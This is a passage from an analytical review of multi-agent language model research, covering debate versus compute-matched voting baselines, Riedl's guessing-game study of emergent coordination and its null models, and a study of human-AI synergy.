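Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a looser model, in which discussion can lean towards truth or towards error. If a wrong agent becomes right with probability 0.2 in each round, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability 0.1, average accuracy drifts towards 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67 percent. Agents that start at 50 percent rise to 55 after one round, and agents that start at 80 percent fall to 76. In this model, the same debate procedure helps agents on hard questions and hurts them on easy ones, which may be one reason why studies disagree. The two rates alone don't show persuasion, because agents that answer again at random also switch in both directions. The rates need to be compared with those of agents that revise without discussion.

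To see how much a bias towards correct answers could help, Choi and colleagues stopped each agent from changing its answer once it was correct. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic from 50 to 68 percent. The method can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key, so they also tried two feasible substitutes. In one, agents keep an answer that matches the majority. In the other, they adopt the majority's answer with probability 0.3. Both improved on ordinary debate, but neither beat the plain vote on average. The best version reached 76.3 percent, against 76.9 for the vote.

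### How many votes a debate is worth

Crediting a debate with a gain requires a larger vote, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for its size. Each silent sample costs one prompt and one answer. A debate of K agents over T rounds, where the first answers count as round one, makes KT calls, and from the second round on each agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the others have just given. If r is the share of a sample's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that belongs to the answer, the debate uses as many tokens as

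k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

silent samples. Take five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as answers, so that r = 0.5. The calls themselves are worth 5 × 2 = 10 samples. In the second round, five agents each read four answers, and those 20 answers cost as much as 10 more samples. The fair opponent for this debate is therefore a vote of 20, four times the number of agents.

Choi and colleagues count rounds from the first revision, so the debates in their main comparison had one more round. At r = 0.5, those debates would be equivalent to 35 samples, while the vote that matched them used 5. If agents reread the whole history instead of only the latest answers, the number of tokens they read grows with the square of the number of rounds.

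Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment applied this standard to Llama3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Debate among five copies over three rounds used about 19,600 tokens per question and got 56.7 percent right. A vote of 16 samples used about 14,000 tokens and got 58.1 percent right. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points against debate to 3.5 points in its favour, so debate could still have a modest benefit, and the result does not show that the two methods are equally accurate. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse than the vote, by 7.2 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 11.8.

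The experiment also included a placebo condition, in which agents received messages of the right length from different questions. They scored 55.0 percent, only 1.7 points below agents that read real answers to the same question. So the content of the messages had little effect on accuracy, though it did make the agents agree. The debaters were unanimously wrong on 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent answers.

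In the audit of nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that only 15 of the 53 advantages that vanished against a sampled baseline had been larger than noise to begin with. Many of these gains may therefore never have existed, whatever the baseline. The selection of studies also matters, because six of the nine are sceptical audits and a single paper supplies 180 of the 516 configurations.

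In the audit's 474 comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, the group did significantly worse in 171 and significantly better in 35. If groups and baselines always performed equally, chance would produce about 12 significant results in each direction. That number is only a rough guide because the comparisons share baselines and the test depends on an assumed correlation, but 35 is enough to justify looking for conditions in which groups help.

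### One agent with the same budget for thought

A group's budget can be used without interaction between agents, either by taking a vote or by letting a single agent think for longer. Tran and Kiela tested the second option. They fixed the number of thinking tokens (the text that a model writes while it reasons), excluding prompts and final answers. A single agent received the whole allowance in one call, while the members of a group divided it. The groups included a debate, in which two agents answer, criticise each other and pass the result to a third, and a sequential team, in which a planner splits the question into steps and each worker hands its result to the next.

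The questions came from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and answering each one required linking several facts. The accuracies below are averages over four models and both datasets.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
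| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

The groups lead only at 100 tokens, where, according to Tran and Kiela, no system produces a useful chain of reasoning. Final answers don't count against the budget, so at 100 tokens the groups may do some of their work in those answers. From 500 tokens on, the single agent leads on average, but its margin over debate shrinks to 0.6 points at the largest budget, so the two perform about equally well when budgets are large.

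The token budgets were upper limits, and the single agents used far fewer tokens than the groups. By the directional rule, this makes a tie more damaging to the groups, but it also means that their wins can't be credited to working as a group. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 percent and the single agent 41.9 percent. Asking the single agent to analyse the question at greater length raised its score to 45.5 percent, so much of the difference probably came from how much thinking the model did.

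Single agents and teams also succeeded on different questions. At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 MuSiQue questions correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a sequential team. On those 72, the team wrote about twice as much as the single agent and considered twice as many people, places and things. On the 124, the team tended to drift away from the question, and in 23 cases it found the right answer but didn't report it.

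### What messages can add

Tran and Kiela explain why one agent should do at least as well with the same reasoning that underlies Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof about agents that share a prompt. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that a group writes on the basis of C. Then, by the data-processing inequality,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An agent that holds C could write the group's messages itself and apply the group's rule for turning messages into an answer. It would be right exactly as often as the group, so its best possible strategy is at least as good as the group's.

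As before, the argument holds only for ideal readers. A very large number determines its prime factors, so a message listing them adds no information, but it helps greatly if the reader can't factor the number. Language models are also limited readers, and a message that spells out an intermediate step may help them more than the text it came from.

Tran and Kiela build this limit into their theory. A model that uses its context poorly is in effect reading a damaged version of C. The inequality doesn't guarantee that this version carries more information than the group's messages, so a group could do better. They tested the prediction by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, with 1,000 thinking tokens. When they masked 30 percent of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70 percent the sequential team did better. When they deleted tokens,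 the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest level, and when they added irrelevant sentences, it led at every level. Making the context longer or thinner was therefore not enough to give the team an advantage.

### Evidence that no agent holds alone

The inequality also stops being a useful constraint when agents start with different information, because no single agent then holds C. Conversation can in principle reach answers that a vote without discussion cannot, as with the two agents who each held one bit of an XOR. Psychologists study this situation with the hidden profile, a design that goes back to work by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, in which a group has to choose among candidates. The facts that everyone knows favour the wrong candidate, and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members.

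Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built such a task, with four candidates, for five copies of Llama3.1-8B and ran 200 cases. All five agents saw the same four criteria, which pointed to a decoy. Each agent also saw two of six further criteria, which pointed to the right candidate.

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Vote of 30 agents with partial evidence | 1.0% |
| Vote of 5 agents with partial evidence | 7.7% |
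| Debate among 5 agents with partial evidence | 18.2% |
| Debate with placebo messages | 24.8% |
| Random choice among four | 25.0% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |

Debate beat silent voting, and by a wide margin when the vote had nearly the same token budget (the vote of 30). This does not show that conversation let the agents pool their evidence, because agents that read messages about other cases did better than agents that read relevant messages, and a blind guess did better than a real debate.

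The decoy explains most of this. Agents with partial evidence chose it in 79 percent of their first answers, so adding voters made a wrong majority more likely. When agents start out this biased towards a wrong answer, anything that makes them abandon it raises their accuracy towards chance. An agent whose four peers also named the decoy abandoned it 63 percent of the time after placebo messages, and 4 percent of the time after real ones. The agents also rarely exchanged all the information they needed, since every agent mentioned all its private criteria in only 6 percent of cases.

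The placebo is an imperfect control because it used 48 percent more tokens than the real debate, and its messages were not wholly irrelevant, since the same four names recurred in every case. But the comparison with chance doesn't depend on the placebo, and it is enough to show that these agents were not combining their evidence well. The last row of the table shows that the model could solve the task once it had all the facts, so the failure was in the exchange between agents. A small model may be unusually bad at this exchange. In a smaller run of 50 cases with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, accuracy was 100 percent with all the evidence and zero with split evidence. That model wrote 94 percent of its text as private thought, which the other agents never saw.

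### Work that divides

Some jobs, such as looking up five companies' accounts, split into parts that don't depend on each other. Five agents can finish such a job sooner than one, though not necessarily better. If a fixed rule only collects their results, the gain comes from division of labour and would not count as emergence in the sense used here. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accordingly treats elapsed time as a resource separate from tokens and money.

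*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues and later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, examines when teams of agents outperform a single agent. Tran and Kiela summarise it as finding that, once computation is equal, the benefits of teams are concentrated in weaker models and harder settings, and shrink or reverse as the underlying model improves because coordination adds overhead. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites the same work as finding that, on tasks that use tools, the gains level off once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. In the 18 comparisons he took from it, all on two coding benchmarks with equal caps on iterations, the group failed to beat the single agent in 13 and trailed by 4.2 points on average.

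Coding tasks may be a poor test of parallel work because one change often has to be made before the next. Tran and Kiela's chained questions may have the same problem. One of their agent groups split each question into roughly independent subtasks and did worse than the single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up, as one would expect when later steps need earlier answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists parallel tool use as a promising case that his audit did not test.

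### The defenders' reply

Defenders of multi-agent systems can fairly object that most of these experiments test debate where it has least to offer. The agents are copies of one model, they read the same prompt, and the questions have short answers that a program can count. Many real tasks have no answer to vote on. Choi and colleagues tried one such task, summarising news articles, and found that the quality of the best summary barely changed over three rounds, but they used only 30 articles. For these tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a different baseline, a single further call that reads all the independent drafts and writes the final version. Because that call already involves one model reading another's output, the comparison would test whether several rounds of debate work better than one round of editing.

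The comparison also depends on how compute is measured. A token count includes every message that a group's members read, although reading a token usually takes less compute than writing one. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* reported gains on MMLU-Pro at similar compute, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes them as undetermined because the study did not match compute on each question.

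External checks could also help. If a program can test the agents' code by running it, it can reject changes that break correct code and accept changes that fix incorrect code, which is a realistic version of freezing correct answers. The silent baseline must then use the same program, since testing can also pick out the independent attempts that work.

Mixing different models is perhaps the most natural suggestion, because different models make different mistakes. Choi and colleagues approximated this by giving copies of one model different professional roles. Debate then scored 84.2 percent on medical questions, compared with 82.4 percent for the vote, a difference of five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, debate scored 80.3 percent and the vote 93.7 percent. Du and colleagues used two separate models, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, on 20 maths problems. ChatGPT solved 14 alone, Bard solved 11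 alone, and together they solved 17. In at least one case, both began with a wrong answer and ChatGPT used Bard's attempt to find the right one.

The Lorge-Solomon formula gives a baseline for the pair. If the models failed independently, at rates of 0.30 and 0.45, at least one would solve a given problem with probability 1 − 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.865, or about 17.3 problems out of 20. But the models tend to fail on the same problems, which would lower the baseline. Talking could therefore still have helped somewhat, though 20 problems are too few to tell.

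## A guessing game in which the choice of null model changes the verdict

The debate experiments judge interaction by its effect on accuracy. Researchers can also examine its effect on how a group behaves, regardless of the group's score. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) does this with groups of ten language model agents that play a guessing game without talking to each other. Riedl concludes that the groups have a capacity for emergence, and that a suitable prompt can turn a collection of agents into a coordinated team. In an appendix, however, two null models lead to opposite verdicts about which groups show emergence.

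### Ten agents and a hidden number

In each round, ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, trying to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. They learn only whether the sum was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many others there are. Robert Goldstone and colleagues developed the game for people, and Riedl reports that human groups solve it reliably by taking on specialised, complementary roles.

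A person guessing a number alone would use binary search, always guessing the middle of the range that is still possible. Ten agents who all do this usually fail. Riedl (2026) gives an example with a target of 55 on a web page with the same title as the paper. Everyone starts with 25, and the sum of 250 is too high. Guesses of 12 and 6 are also too high, with sums of 120 and 60, and guesses of 3, 4 and 5 are then too low. Ten identical whole-number guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group swings between 50 and 60. To reach 55, the agents have to differ, for instance with five guessing 5 and five guessing 6.

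The agents can influence each other only through the feedback. One agent's guess changes the sum, which can change the feedback and therefore everyone's next guess. But all ten agents get the same feedback, so their guesses tend to move together even if no agent takes the others into account. A test for coordination has to distinguish this shared movement from adjustment to other agents.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents got the rules and advice to use binary search. In the persona condition, each agent also got a character to play, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition, named for the ability to reason about what others think, agents got a persona and were asked to think about what others might guess and to complement them. This prompt still recommended binary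 search first, and reasoning about others only as a secondary approach.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. With 200 groups in each, the comparison could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points, so the prompts may have had a modest effect on success. Riedl's claims about coordination, however, are based mainly on measures of the agents' behaviour.

### Splitting information into four parts

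The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Partial information decomposition, the method that Williams and Beer introduced, splits the information that two sources carry about an outcome into redundant, unique and synergistic parts:

I(X1, X2; Y) = Red + Un1 + Un2 + Syn

I(X1; Y) = Red + Un1

I(X2; Y) = Red + Un2

A researcher can estimate the left-hand sides from data, but that gives three equations for four unknowns. Subtracting the last two equations from the first gives

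Syn − Red = I(X1, X2; Y) − I(X1; Y) − I(X2; Y)

The data therefore determine how far synergy exceeds redundancy, but not how much of either there is. To get separate amounts, the researcher has to add a definition, usually of redundancy.

A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X1; Y) and I(X2; Y). For the AND function, whose two inputs jointly carry 0.81 bits about the outcome, this gives 0.31 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also describe a definition in which synergy is the most information one can disclose about the outcome without revealing anything about either input alone. By that definition, AND has 0.31 bits of synergy. The probabilities are known exactly, so the difference is not due to sampling error.

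### Two measures of emergence

Riedl's practical criterion compares the group with its members. Let V be the group's error, meaning the sum of the guesses minus the target, and let Xk be agent k's guess minus a tenth of the target. The score is

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X1 now; V next) + … + I(X10 now; V next)]

A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' separate predictions do when added together. Riedl takes this as a sign of synergy over time.

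A negative score does not rule out synergy, because the sum counts shared information once for every agent that carries it. Suppose the ten agents all carry the same 0.1 bits about the next error, and the group's error carries those 0.1 bits plus 0.5 bits that no agent carries alone. The group term is 0.6 bits and the sum is 1.0 bits, so the score is −0.4 even though there are 0.5 bits of synergy.

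A positive score doesn't establish interaction either. Suppose ten agents never affect each other, their guesses are normally distributed, and each agent's guess has a correlation of 0.9 with its next one. Their total then also has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, so it provides about 1.20 bits of information about that value. Each agent's guess provides only about 0.06 bits about the next total, which adds up to 0.61 for all ten. Subtracting this from 1.20 gives a score of about +0.59, although the agents only remember their own guesses. The synergy comes from adding up the guesses, since a single guess is a poor predictor of the total of ten.

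Riedl's other main measure, emergence capacity, does not need a group-wide signal. It measures how well two agents' current guesses predict the pair's next guesses, and extracts the synergistic part. Riedl computes it for all 45 pairs in a group and takes the median. A null result on this measure cannot rule out synergy that requires three or more agents. The median can also miss synergy that occurs in only a minority of pairs. If the ten agents formed five complementary pairs, only those 5 of the 45 would show synergy, and the median could still be zero.

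Memory can also inflate emergence capacity. Suppose two agents each start at random with a high or a low guess and then repeat it. Together, their current guesses carry 2 bits about the pair's next guesses, and each agent's guess alone carries 1 bit. The minimum rule counts that 1 bit as redundant, although the agents know different things. That leaves no unique information, so the equations give 1 bit of synergy between two agents that have never interacted. Williams and Beer's original redundancy measure, which Riedl uses in his main analysis, gives the same result. The BROJA measure would instead assign each agent 1 bit of unique information and find no synergy.

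Riedl and Rosas warn that the minimum rule can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. They recommend that researchers check their software on simple functions with known answers, including one on which the minimum rule and BROJA disagree. They also ask for a second redundancy measure from a different family that could disagree with the first. Riedl used two measures, but both make the same mistake in the example of the two agents with memory.

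Small samples add another upward bias. Riedl sorts the guesses into two bins, low and high, so a pair's current and next guesses can combine in 16 ways. With three bins there are 81 combinations. A group that plays 15 rounds provides only 14 transitions between rounds, and about 23 percent of groups solve the game before round ten. With so few observations, chance patterns look like information. The raw scores are therefore hard to interpret without a null model that has similar memory and similarly short series.

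### What each null model preserves

Riedl uses two kinds of surrogate data, each made by shuffling the real data to destroy one kind of dependence and keep the rest. He also builds a functional null, a set of artificial agents that play the game by a fixed rule.

| Null model | Preserves | Destroys or removes | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row shuffle | The ten guesses in each round, and so the group's error | Which agent made which guess | Lasting differences between agents matter |
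| Block shuffle | Short runs of rounds, with all agents' guesses kept together | The order of the runs | Patterns over longer stretches of time matter |
| Functional null | Deviations from plain binary search | Whatever plain binary search predicts | The agents do something beyond the standard search |

The row shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round. If one agent usually guesses low and another high, the shuffle erases these roles but leaves the group's total unchanged. A test against this shuffle can therefore detect roles, but agents with different fixed habits would pass it even if they never adjusted to each other.

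The main text describes the block shuffle as preserving each agent's own dynamics while disrupting the alignment between agents. But the procedure in the appendix moves all agents' guesses together in blocks, which keeps guesses from the same round together and breaks up longer sequences, including each agent's own. A group that beats this shuffle may therefore be coordinated, or it may just be ten agents whose guesses each depend on their own earlier guesses.

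Riedl tries to remove some of this memory before shuffling. He fits a straight line to each agent's guesses over time and analyses what is left, an approach called the time-trend null here. But binary search does not follow a straight line. In the example with a target of 55, the guesses drop steeply from 25 to 3 and then stay near 5. Subtracting a straight line leaves values that are high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the end. This slow curve does not come from coordination, but shuffling blocks of two rounds destroys most of it, so real data that contain it can score higher than the shuffled data.

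The functional null addresses this problem more directly. Riedl introduced it because removing a linear trend may not remove the trend actually in the data. He simulates naive agents that all use deterministic binary search and measures how real agents deviate from them. Groups of naive agents generally fail unless the target is divisible by the group size. This null suits the experiment well because all three prompts tell the agents to begin with binary search.

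### The reversal

The two approaches give sharply different results when Riedl measures emergence capacity with three bins instead of two. For each group, he subtracts the median score of the shuffled data from the observed score. He then tests whether these differences tend to be above zero with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses their signs and relative sizes.

| Condition | p-value, time-trend null | p-value, functional null |
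|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.0000032 | 0.896 |
| Theory of mind | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Under the time-trend null, the plain and persona groups show emergence capacity and the theory-of-mind groups do not. Under the functional null, only the theory-of-mind groups show it. The agents, their guesses and the measure are the same under both nulls.

The tests are one-sided, so a p-value near 1 means the scores tended to fall below the null. A test in the opposite direction would give about 0.001 for the plain groups under the functional null, and about 0.009 for the theory-of-mind groups under the time-trend null. The direction of the effect, as well as its significance, therefore depends on the null. Neither result comes from a test with too little data to detect an effect.

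Binary search is a plausible explanation. If plain agents mostly follow the advice in their prompt, much of the predictability of their guesses comes from the search. Subtracting a straight line removes only part of that pattern, and the rest counts as synergy. The functional null removes the search, and the apparent synergy disappears. Agents that think about each other depart from the search more often, so some structure may remain after subtracting the functional null.

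Riedl says the three-bin analyses are consistent with his main results and support emergence. He says more broadly that plain groups have strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment between agents, while the theory-of-mind prompt produces complementary behaviour directed at the goal. On this account, a null that removes the shared search should leave a signal mainly in the theory-of-mind groups, which fits one aspect of the reversal. He also calls synergy over time mostly spurious in groups of a smaller model that get stuck swinging between too high and too low.

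A sceptic can reply that this defence gives up part of the claim. Riedl reports emergence in all three conditions and says that baselines without coordination do not explain it. For emergence capacity with three bins, only one condition remains positive under the functional null. Researchers cannot support emergence in all three by using the time-trend null for the plain and persona groups and the functional null for the theory-of-mind groups, because that would mean choosing the null for each condition after seeing the results.

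The remaining result is also fairly weak. Its p-value of 0.025 is above the threshold of about 0.017 that a standard correction for testing three conditions would require. The subtraction could also create some of the signal. If the naive agents swing between 5 and 6 while the real agents hold steady, subtracting the naive guesses can put the same swing into every agent's data. This is most likely to happen where real agents depart most from binary search, and the theory-of-mind prompt encourages such departures.

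The number of bins matters too. With two bins and the time-trend null, the theory-of-mind groups had a p-value of 0.099, which Riedl calls marginally significant. With three bins it was 0.991. When he compared raw two-bin data with shuffled data, 18 percent of theory-of-mind groups had significant emergence capacity, against 37 percent of plain groups and 44 percent of persona groups. Yet the paper's web page describes emergence capacity as significantly elevated in the theory-of-mind condition. Which condition appears most emergent therefore depends on the analysis.

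The practical criterion gives more stable results. With two bins and all conditions pooled, the median corrected score is 0.073 after removing the time trend and 0.110 after subtracting binary search, and both are highly significant. With three bins and the time-trend null, all three conditions are significant, with p-values of 0.00003, 0.001 and 0.009. These results are the best evidence of something beyond simple search. But independent agents with memory can also produce a positive score on this criterion, and the functional null removes only the memory that deterministic binary search would create.

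A more direct test would change the experiment by giving each agent the recorded feedback from another group with the same target. Researchers could then combine ten such agents into a nominal group. The agents would keep their prompts, personas, random variation and memory, and they would all respond to the same feedback, but their guesses could no longer affect it. If these groups scored as high as real ones, mutual adjustment would not be needed to explain the score.

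### Significant together but not one by one

On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 percent of the 600 groups, or about 21, had a p-value below 0.05 when Riedl compared them with shuffled data. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent, or 30 groups. But when he combined all the p-values with Fisher's method, the combined p-value was below 10^−16.

Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

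F = −2 (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pk)

If no group has an effect, and the tests are independent and correctly calibrated, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Many p-values that are not significant alone can combine into strong evidence. For example, if all 600 groups had a p-value of 0.25, the combined p-value would be below 10^−16. The two findings can therefore both be correct.

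Assuming independence is reasonable here, because Riedl gave the groups separate random seeds and targets and let them share no state. Calibration is a bigger concern, because the shuffling may push every group's p-value slightly downward if it destroys some ordinary memory along with coordination. This would hardly matter for one group, but Fisher's method would add up the same small error 600 times. With a limited number of shuffles, a group may also beat them all, and setting its p-value to exactly zero would make F infinite.

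The null hypothesis of the combined test is that no group has any effect, so rejecting it doesn't show that a typical group is emergent or that the effect is large. In groups of Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, 3.3 percent of individual tests were significant, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but combining the tests with Fisher's method gave a p-value of 1.

### Roles, predictability and success

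The evidence that agents differ from each other is stronger than the evidence that they coordinate. Riedl fitted statistical models that test whether agents have different average contributions or change their guesses at different rates. These models use the guesses themselves, so they don't depend on bins or on a definition of redundancy. More groups had distinct agents when the agents were given personas, and the theory-of-mind prompt increased the number further. The particular personas in a group had no detectable effect on its success. Agents must be distinct to take on complementary roles, but people with different habits are distinct even if they work alone.

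Riedl also measured how well the current guesses of three agents predict the group's next error. Riedl and Rosas report that a version of this measure, scaled by the uncertainty of the error, is indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona conditions and much higher in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 2.9 × 10^−14). However, the measure includes redundant information, and the part that three agents add beyond the best pair among them was lower in the theory-of-mind groups than in the plain groups. Thinking about others seems to make a group more predictable, which may reflect alignment more than synergy.

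Linking these measures to success is difficult because successful groups stop playing, which leaves failing groups more time to develop complex patterns. Synergy could therefore appear to cause failure. To address this, Riedl measured only the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for groups that had already finished. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). He interprets redundancy as agreement on the goal and synergy as complementary contributions, and argues that a group needs both.

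Riedl also estimated how much the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by increasing synergy. The estimate was 3.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 7 and a p-value of 0.053. Riedl calls this marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. The experiment randomised the prompts but not the synergy, so something else that the prompt changed could explain the link between synergy and success.

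Agents can also succeed by chance. If ten agents near the end of their search each pick 5 or 6 at random, they hit a target of 55 with probability 252/1,024, or about 25 percent per round. Over ten rounds, they would succeed about 94 percent of the time without any roles or coordination. For a target of 51, the probability is only about 1 percent per round. But the 55 case shows that the naive agents in the functional null fail partly because they are deterministic. A null with some randomness would be a fairer baseline for success.

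Riedl's preliminary experiments are compatible with this explanation. He varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, across 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50 percent, and each additional agent reduced them by about 8 percent. Randomness might help agents develop different roles, or it might only help them reach the right sum.

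### Other models

Riedl repeated the game with four other models. The table gives the results for the plain, persona and theory-of-mind conditions in that order. The p-values for emergence capacity come from the Wilcoxon test, and those for the practical criterion from Fisher's method.

| Model | Success rate | Emergence capacity, p | Practical criterion, combined p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 0.252, 0.020, 0.061 | 1.000 |
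| Llama-3.1-70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 0.110, 0.012, 0.200 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 0.006, 0.193, 0.003 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | all below 10^−9 | 0.00024 |

The theory-of-mind prompt did better than personas alone only for Llama-3.1-70B, and only by 2 percentage points. These differences are noisy, because Riedl ran about 100 groups per condition, but they give little reason to think that reasoning about others makes groups more successful. Personas may be more useful, since they raised the success rate by 15 points for Gemini and 20 for Qwen3.

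Llama-3.1-70B shows significant emergence capacity only with personas, while Gemini shows it in the other two conditions. On the practical criterion, Gemini's combined p-value is 0.662, but the Wilcoxon test on the corrected scores gives 0.000005 for its theory-of-mind groups. Riedl concludes that other models also have a capacity for emergence, with some variation. The results suggest that GPT-4.1 isn't unique, but they don't show that the prompts have the same effect across models.

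Qwen3 had trouble playing the game. When its agents found that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, they often reasoned in circles instead of realising that the other agents' guesses might have changed. Some considered the other agents but could not settle on a number. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". To get the model to answer, he told it to repeat its last guess if it kept re-evaluating. Agents that repeat guesses have the kind of memory that can look like synergy between a pair, so this instruction may have contributed to Qwen3's very small p-values.

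### Should every claim of emergence meet this standard?

Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers should ground all claims of emergence in information decomposition. Researchers who study network components, groups of agents, and people working with AI all use the word "synergy" but measure different things, so they can't compare their claims or even properly disagree about them. Riedl and Rosas's criterion of task-relevant synergy would at least make clear what each claim means.

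One objection is that simpler measures, such as ordinary mutual information, are easier to estimate and often good enough. Riedl and Rosas accept that these measures are useful and do not want to replace them, but they argue that simple measures mix redundancy with synergy, so researchers need the vocabulary of decomposition to say what a given number measures. They reply similarly to supporters of O-information, a summary measure that shows whether redundancy or synergy dominates in a system. O-information is much easier to compute for large systems, but it doesn't show how much redundancy or synergy there is.

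Others may prefer to model interactions directly, for example as networks in which one link can join several parts. Riedl and Rosas regard such models as complementary. These models can show that pairwise links fail to explain a pattern, but not whether the remaining information is redundant or synergistic with respect to a particular outcome.

Critics could also object that circuits, agents and human teams are too different for one theory. Riedl and Rosas respond that this is an empirical question, and they offer predictions that could fail. For instance, language models often do worse when a user spreads instructions over several messages. Riedl and Rosas predict that this loss will be larger for tasks that require more synergy, and they would count finding no such relationship as evidence against their idea. Here they treat emergence as a hypothesis, even though they recommend one framework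 for studying it.

Researchers have to choose the parts, the outcome, the time span and a measure of redundancy. In the guessing game, Riedl treated each agent as a part and looked one round ahead, which suits quick swings between high and low but may miss roles that develop more slowly. He varied the outcome, using the group's error, the next guesses of each pair, and a statistical summary of all the guesses. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to justify such choices and to try at least one alternative. The reversal came from another choice, the null model. Riedl and Rosas include this choice in their reporting guidelines, but they summarize the experiment as confirming emergence and list the functional null among the checks that support the result.

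They acknowledge that a negative score on their practical criterion is inconclusive and that the pairwise test misses higher-order synergy. A full decomposition would avoid both problems, but its number of terms grows so quickly that it becomes intractable for six or more sources, and Riedl's groups have ten. For groups of that size, the available tests can provide evidence of synergy, but a null result cannot rule it out.

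## People working with AI: a well-powered null on interaction

Riedl's groups of ten agents had too many sources for a full decomposition of information, but a person working with a chatbot makes only two. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems alone and with an AI system. They report significant synergy and conclude that skill at working with AI is distinct from skill at solving problems alone.

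### The questions and the second attempt

Some participants worked with GPT-4o and others with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Working alone, people got about 56 percent of the answers right, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama 39 percent, according to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*. After adjusting for question difficulty and user ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23.

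The data probably come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a public dataset with the same models, subjects and procedure. It uses 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. Paid online workers answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. Some were randomly assigned to try each of the nine alone before opening the chat, while the others could use the chatbot immediately.

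Nobody in this design answered the same question twice without AI. People who tried a question alone first were making a second attempt when they answered with AI, so part of any improvement may come from taking another look. Chang and colleagues report that these people corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers once they had the chatbot, and changed 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. Guessing would not produce a 54 percent correction rate, since someone who drops a wrong option and picks randomly among the other three is right only 33 percent of the time. But people who reread a maths problem may do better than guess, and the study did not measure by how much.

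The people who went straight to the chatbot are a partial control, because they had not answered the question before. If they gained as much as the others, a second attempt could not be the main reason. But the extra time spent chatting might still help on its own. A third group that revised its answers alone, for as long as the others chatted, would separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of a second attempt and extra time.

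### Solo ability and collaborative ability

Riedl and Weidmann use item response theory, a method for scoring exams that places people and questions on a common scale. In its simplest version, a person's ability minus the question's difficulty gives the log-odds of a correct answer. If p is the probability of being right, the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a 50 percent chance corresponds to 0. Riedl and Weidmann give each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. If b is the difficulty of the question, a simplified version of their model is

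log-odds alone = θ − b

log-odds with AI = κ − b

The full model also estimates the ability of the AI.

Riedl and Rosas report that including a separate κ improved their model's predictions by 50.9 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 10.2. This is strong evidence for two abilities, because a separate κ would not improve the predictions if solo ability determined how well people do with AI. The pilot study *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) also suggests two abilities, since cognitive ability predicted how accurately people forecast alone but not who succeeded with AI.

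A separate ability may not be an ability to collaborate, because people may also differ in how much they benefit from a second look or from more time on a question. The control group is missing, so κ would reflect those differences too.

### The elimination argument

Riedl and Rosas use the study to argue that the improvement must come from synergy, because unique human information, unique AI information and redundancy cannot explain it.

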